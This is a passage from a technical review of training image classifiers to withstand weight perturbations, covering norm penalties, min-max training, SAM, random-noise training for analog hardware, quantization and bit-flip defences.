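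### Training against weight changes alone

In their main paper, Tsai and colleagues leave out the input attack and train with

cross-entropy + λ·D + μ·Σ_l (largest row sum + largest column sum of layer l).

D is Theorem 3's limit on the change in margin. The last term comes from Theorem 4, where products of these norms increase the complexity. A change of at most D in every margin can raise the cross-entropy by at most D. With λ = 1, the first two terms would therefore cap the worst-case loss wherever D is valid. The experiments used λ = 0.0125 on MNIST and about 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, so the minimized loss gives no such guarantee. Such small coefficients indicate how loose D is. Because these margin bounds assume the worst change in each layer, Evans and Tanner call them far less precise than their own.

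Tsai and colleagues tested how the norm penalty affects the gap by training on 1,000 MNIST images and attacking the weights with 200 PGD steps. The measured gap narrowed as μ increased. The table shows test accuracy under attack at r = 0.001, with ordinary ℓ2 weight decay in the last row for comparison.

| Penalty and training radius | μ = 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
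| Norm penalty, r = 0.01 | 67.93% | 72.89% | 75.10% | 71.97% | 72.47% |
| Norm penalty, r = 0.05 | 67.95% | 68.59% | 68.16% | 67.72% | 67.07% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, r = 0.01 | 68.13% | 74.72% | 71.55% | 68.92% | 63.72% |

At the larger training radius, accuracy on new images ended slightly lower than it began, so the gap must have narrowed because accuracy on the training images fell more.

Weight decay at μ = 0.004 cut the gap from 5.87 to 0.85 points and raised accuracy by 3.4 points, though stronger weight decay widened the gap again. The result at μ = 0.004 contradicts Tsai and colleagues' conclusion that only their penalty helps reduce the gap and improve robustness.

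Differences between runs may also be larger than the effects of the penalties. At μ = 0, the norm penalty, ℓ1 decay and ℓ2 decay all vanish, so the three series should have similar accuracies. With a training radius of 0.05, however, the accuracies were 67.95%, 38.34% and 65.78%, respectively. Unless some other setting differed, repeating the same training can change the result by nearly 30 points. The paper reports no error bars.

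The CIFAR-10 experiment used a small convolutional network, a training radius of 0.01 and μ = 0.0001. These are its test accuracies:

| λ | Clean | r = 0.001 | r = 0.0015 | r = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.73% | 13.08% | 10.15% | 10.00% |
| 0.0004 | 51.10% | 33.90% | 23.16% | 11.58% |
| 0.00045 | 47.28% | 36.82% | 27.78% | 16.53% |
| 0.0005 | 42.71% | 38.68% | 30.20% | 11.50% |
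| 0.00055 | 42.79% | 32.90% | 25.30% | 17.10% |
| 0.0006 | 38.17% | 30.21% | 24.55% | 17.55% |

At r = 0.001, the best network gained 25.6 points over the standard one but lost 16 points of clean accuracy. With larger λ, accuracy at that radius fell too. Even the standard network is weak by current standards, since the ResNet-18 in the SAM comparison reached 94.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much accuracy a modern network would lose.

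One reason strong penalties backfire may be that they shrink the weights. Halving all the weights of the MNIST network divides every margin by 16 but divides the damage from a fixed small change to one layer by only 8. The network becomes twice as sensitive to that change relative to its margins, even though both penalties fall. A strong penalty can therefore favor smaller weights that make the network easier to attack.

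### What the weight attack measured

The MNIST experiments also include a network trained directly against PGD attacks on its weights (min-max training). The table gives accuracy under the weight attack for this network, a standard network, and one trained with both penalties.

| Training | r = 0.001 | r = 0.005 | r = 0.008 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.32% | 19.01% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 8.92% |
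| Both penalties | 80.3% | 50.2% | 39.87% | 39.83% | 39.57% |
| Min-max on weights | 10% | 12% | 14% | 10% | 12% |

The standard network's accuracies under attack, 9.74% and 8.92%, are exactly what a network would score by labeling every image "8" or every image "5", since the 10,000 MNIST test images include 974 eights and 892 fives. This suggests that the attacker used one weight change for the whole test set, because choosing a separate change for each image could have pushed accuracy well below 9%. If so, the experiment estimates the shared risk, while the theorems behind the penalties concern the higher per-example risk.

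The penalized network's accuracy falls by only 0.3 points between r = 0.008 and r = 0.02, which is suspiciously little given that the attacker's radius grows two and a half times. The attack may have stalled, for example because hidden units switched off and their gradients vanished. A stronger attack could lower the accuracy much further, and ruling this out with a certificate is hard at these radii.

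### Why min-max training failed on this network

Tsai and colleagues object in principle to min-max training over weights because the minimization and the maximization both act on the weights. They call it "not meaningful" in one paper and "invalid in notion" in the other. However, SAM and AWP use this kind of training successfully.

The min-max objective is well defined, since training looks for the weights whose highest nearby loss is lowest. The failed network had only 10% accuracy even at r = 0.001, where a standard network kept 70%. It had apparently learned almost nothing, so its results show that the optimization failed and are not evidence that a successful min-max run would give little robustness.

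The size of the perturbation is the most likely reason. An element-wise radius of 0.01 over 110,912 weights allows a total change of length up to 3.3. Jacobson and colleagues used SAM with perturbations of length 0.2 to 0.8 on a ResNet-18, which has about a hundred times as many weights. Even at 0.8, the root-mean-square change per weight is 0.00024, about 40 times smaller than 0.01.

If the weights in the first layer of the MNIST network have a typical size of 0.05, a common scale at the start of training, the allowed change is 20% of that layer's norm. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that its method, AWP, worked at 0.5%, and that the training images were already hard to fit at 2%.

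SAM also performs worse when its perturbation is too large. With a perturbation length of 0.8, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.3% to 72.3%, and accuracy under strong weight noise fell from 47.1% to 19.0%. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. Large worst-case steps push training into flat regions early on, where the gradients are too small for progress.

The choice of norm probably matters less. To first order, an element-wise attack that changes each weight by at most r raises the loss by r‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient. A Euclidean attack of the same total length raises it by r√k‖g‖₂, where k is the number of weights, which is always at least as much. If the gradient's entries look like Gaussian noise, the element-wise attack raises the loss by about 80% as much as the Euclidean one. However, the element-wise attack perturbs layers with small weights more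 relative to their size, which AWP avoids by setting each layer's limit relative to its weights.

The update rule is another possible cause, and Tsai and colleagues do not specify theirs. SAM and AWP compute the gradient at the perturbed weights but then remove the perturbation. For example, if the loss is w²/2, with w = 0.5, r = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker raises w to 0.51 and the training step lowers it by 0.0051. Removing the perturbation gives 0.4949, which is closer to the minimum. A program that left the perturbation in place would end at 0.5049, farther from the minimum than it started.

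Approximate inner maximization is unlikely to be the problem. Lin computes the input and weight perturbations simultaneously from the unperturbed network, and argues that the input attack usually stays effective if the weight perturbation is small. Running the MNIST experiment with AWP's relative radius and update rule would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

### Training for large random noise

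Random weight noise is easier to train against than a worst-case attack, and it is often more realistic for analog chips. Jacobson and colleagues also tested SAM in the CIFAR-100 experiments on random-noise training described earlier. Each table entry is the accuracy at the best strength they found for that method and test noise. In the ramped versions, the perturbation starts at zero and grows quadratically during training.

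| Training | Test noise 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SGD) | 77.24% | 71.95% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| SAM, constant | 79.12% | 76.82% | 66.51% | 53.61% |
| Random noise, constant | 77.65% | 76.26% | 71.04% | 61.36% |
| SAM, ramped | 79.49% | 77.13% | 68.11% | 60.24% |
| Random noise, ramped | 78.26% | 77.00% | 72.43% | 65.27% |

SAM worked better when the noise was small, and random perturbations worked better when it was large. Ramping helped both methods most at the highest noise level, which fits the vanishing-gradient explanation, since large perturbations do the most harm early in training. With a ramp, SAM's best final length rose from 0.3 to 1.0. Random perturbations were clearly better at noise levels of 0.05 and 0.07, but in some of the other comparisons the methods differed by less than the spread between noise samples.

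An effect similar to robust overfitting also occurs with weight noise. Under standard training, accuracy with noisy weights peaked early and then declined while clean accuracy kept rising. SAM delayed the decline, and strong enough random noise prevented it.

In simulations of two kinds of analog memory, the best training method differed between them. On resistive memory, which has large errors, random-noise training reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for SAM and 65.6% for standard training. On a type of flash memory with errors about a tenth as large, SAM reached 80.3% and standard training 79.3%, while random-noise training did slightly worse than both.

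Real noise may also change while a chip is in use. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) notes that most noise-based training assumes fixed noise, and instead varies the noise level during training to match changing conditions. None of these experiments includes a worst-case input attack, so they do not show how these networks would perform in the joint test.

### Rounding and bit flips

Tsai and colleagues' most practical result concerns quantization. When they rounded the MNIST weights to 2 bits, the standard network lost 85.14 points of accuracy and the network trained with their penalties lost 28.71. If the four values that 2 bits allow are evenly spaced between −0.3 and 0.3, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.1, ten times the training radius. The penalties therefore helped against perturbations much larger than those they were designed for.

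This does not necessarily mean that the penalized network is flatter, because its weights also cluster more tightly around zero. If fewer weights are extreme, the four values can lie closer together, and rounding changes the weights less.

A network that stays accurate on clean images after quantization could still fail when an attacker alters the images. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites earlier work in which plain quantization made networks more vulnerable to input attacks, because rounding amplified the disturbance as it passed through the layers.

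Bit flips are a harder problem than rounding. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) finds that flipping a few sign bits can disable a network, and that storing each weight as a single bit gives negligible protection by itself. According to *SANAI* (2026), the potential damage in a ResNet-18 is concentrated in the top 1% of weights. An element-wise ball that included even one sign flip would have to let every weight move by half its range at once, and no useful network could withstand that.

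Some recent defences therefore protect the stored weights instead of training the network to tolerate changes to them. *SANAI* embeds error-correcting information in the weights without using extra memory. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) hides the order of the channels in each layer to make it harder for an attacker to find the most damaging weights. Both methods rely on secret keys, and neither bounds the network's error if an attacker succeeds in changing the weights.
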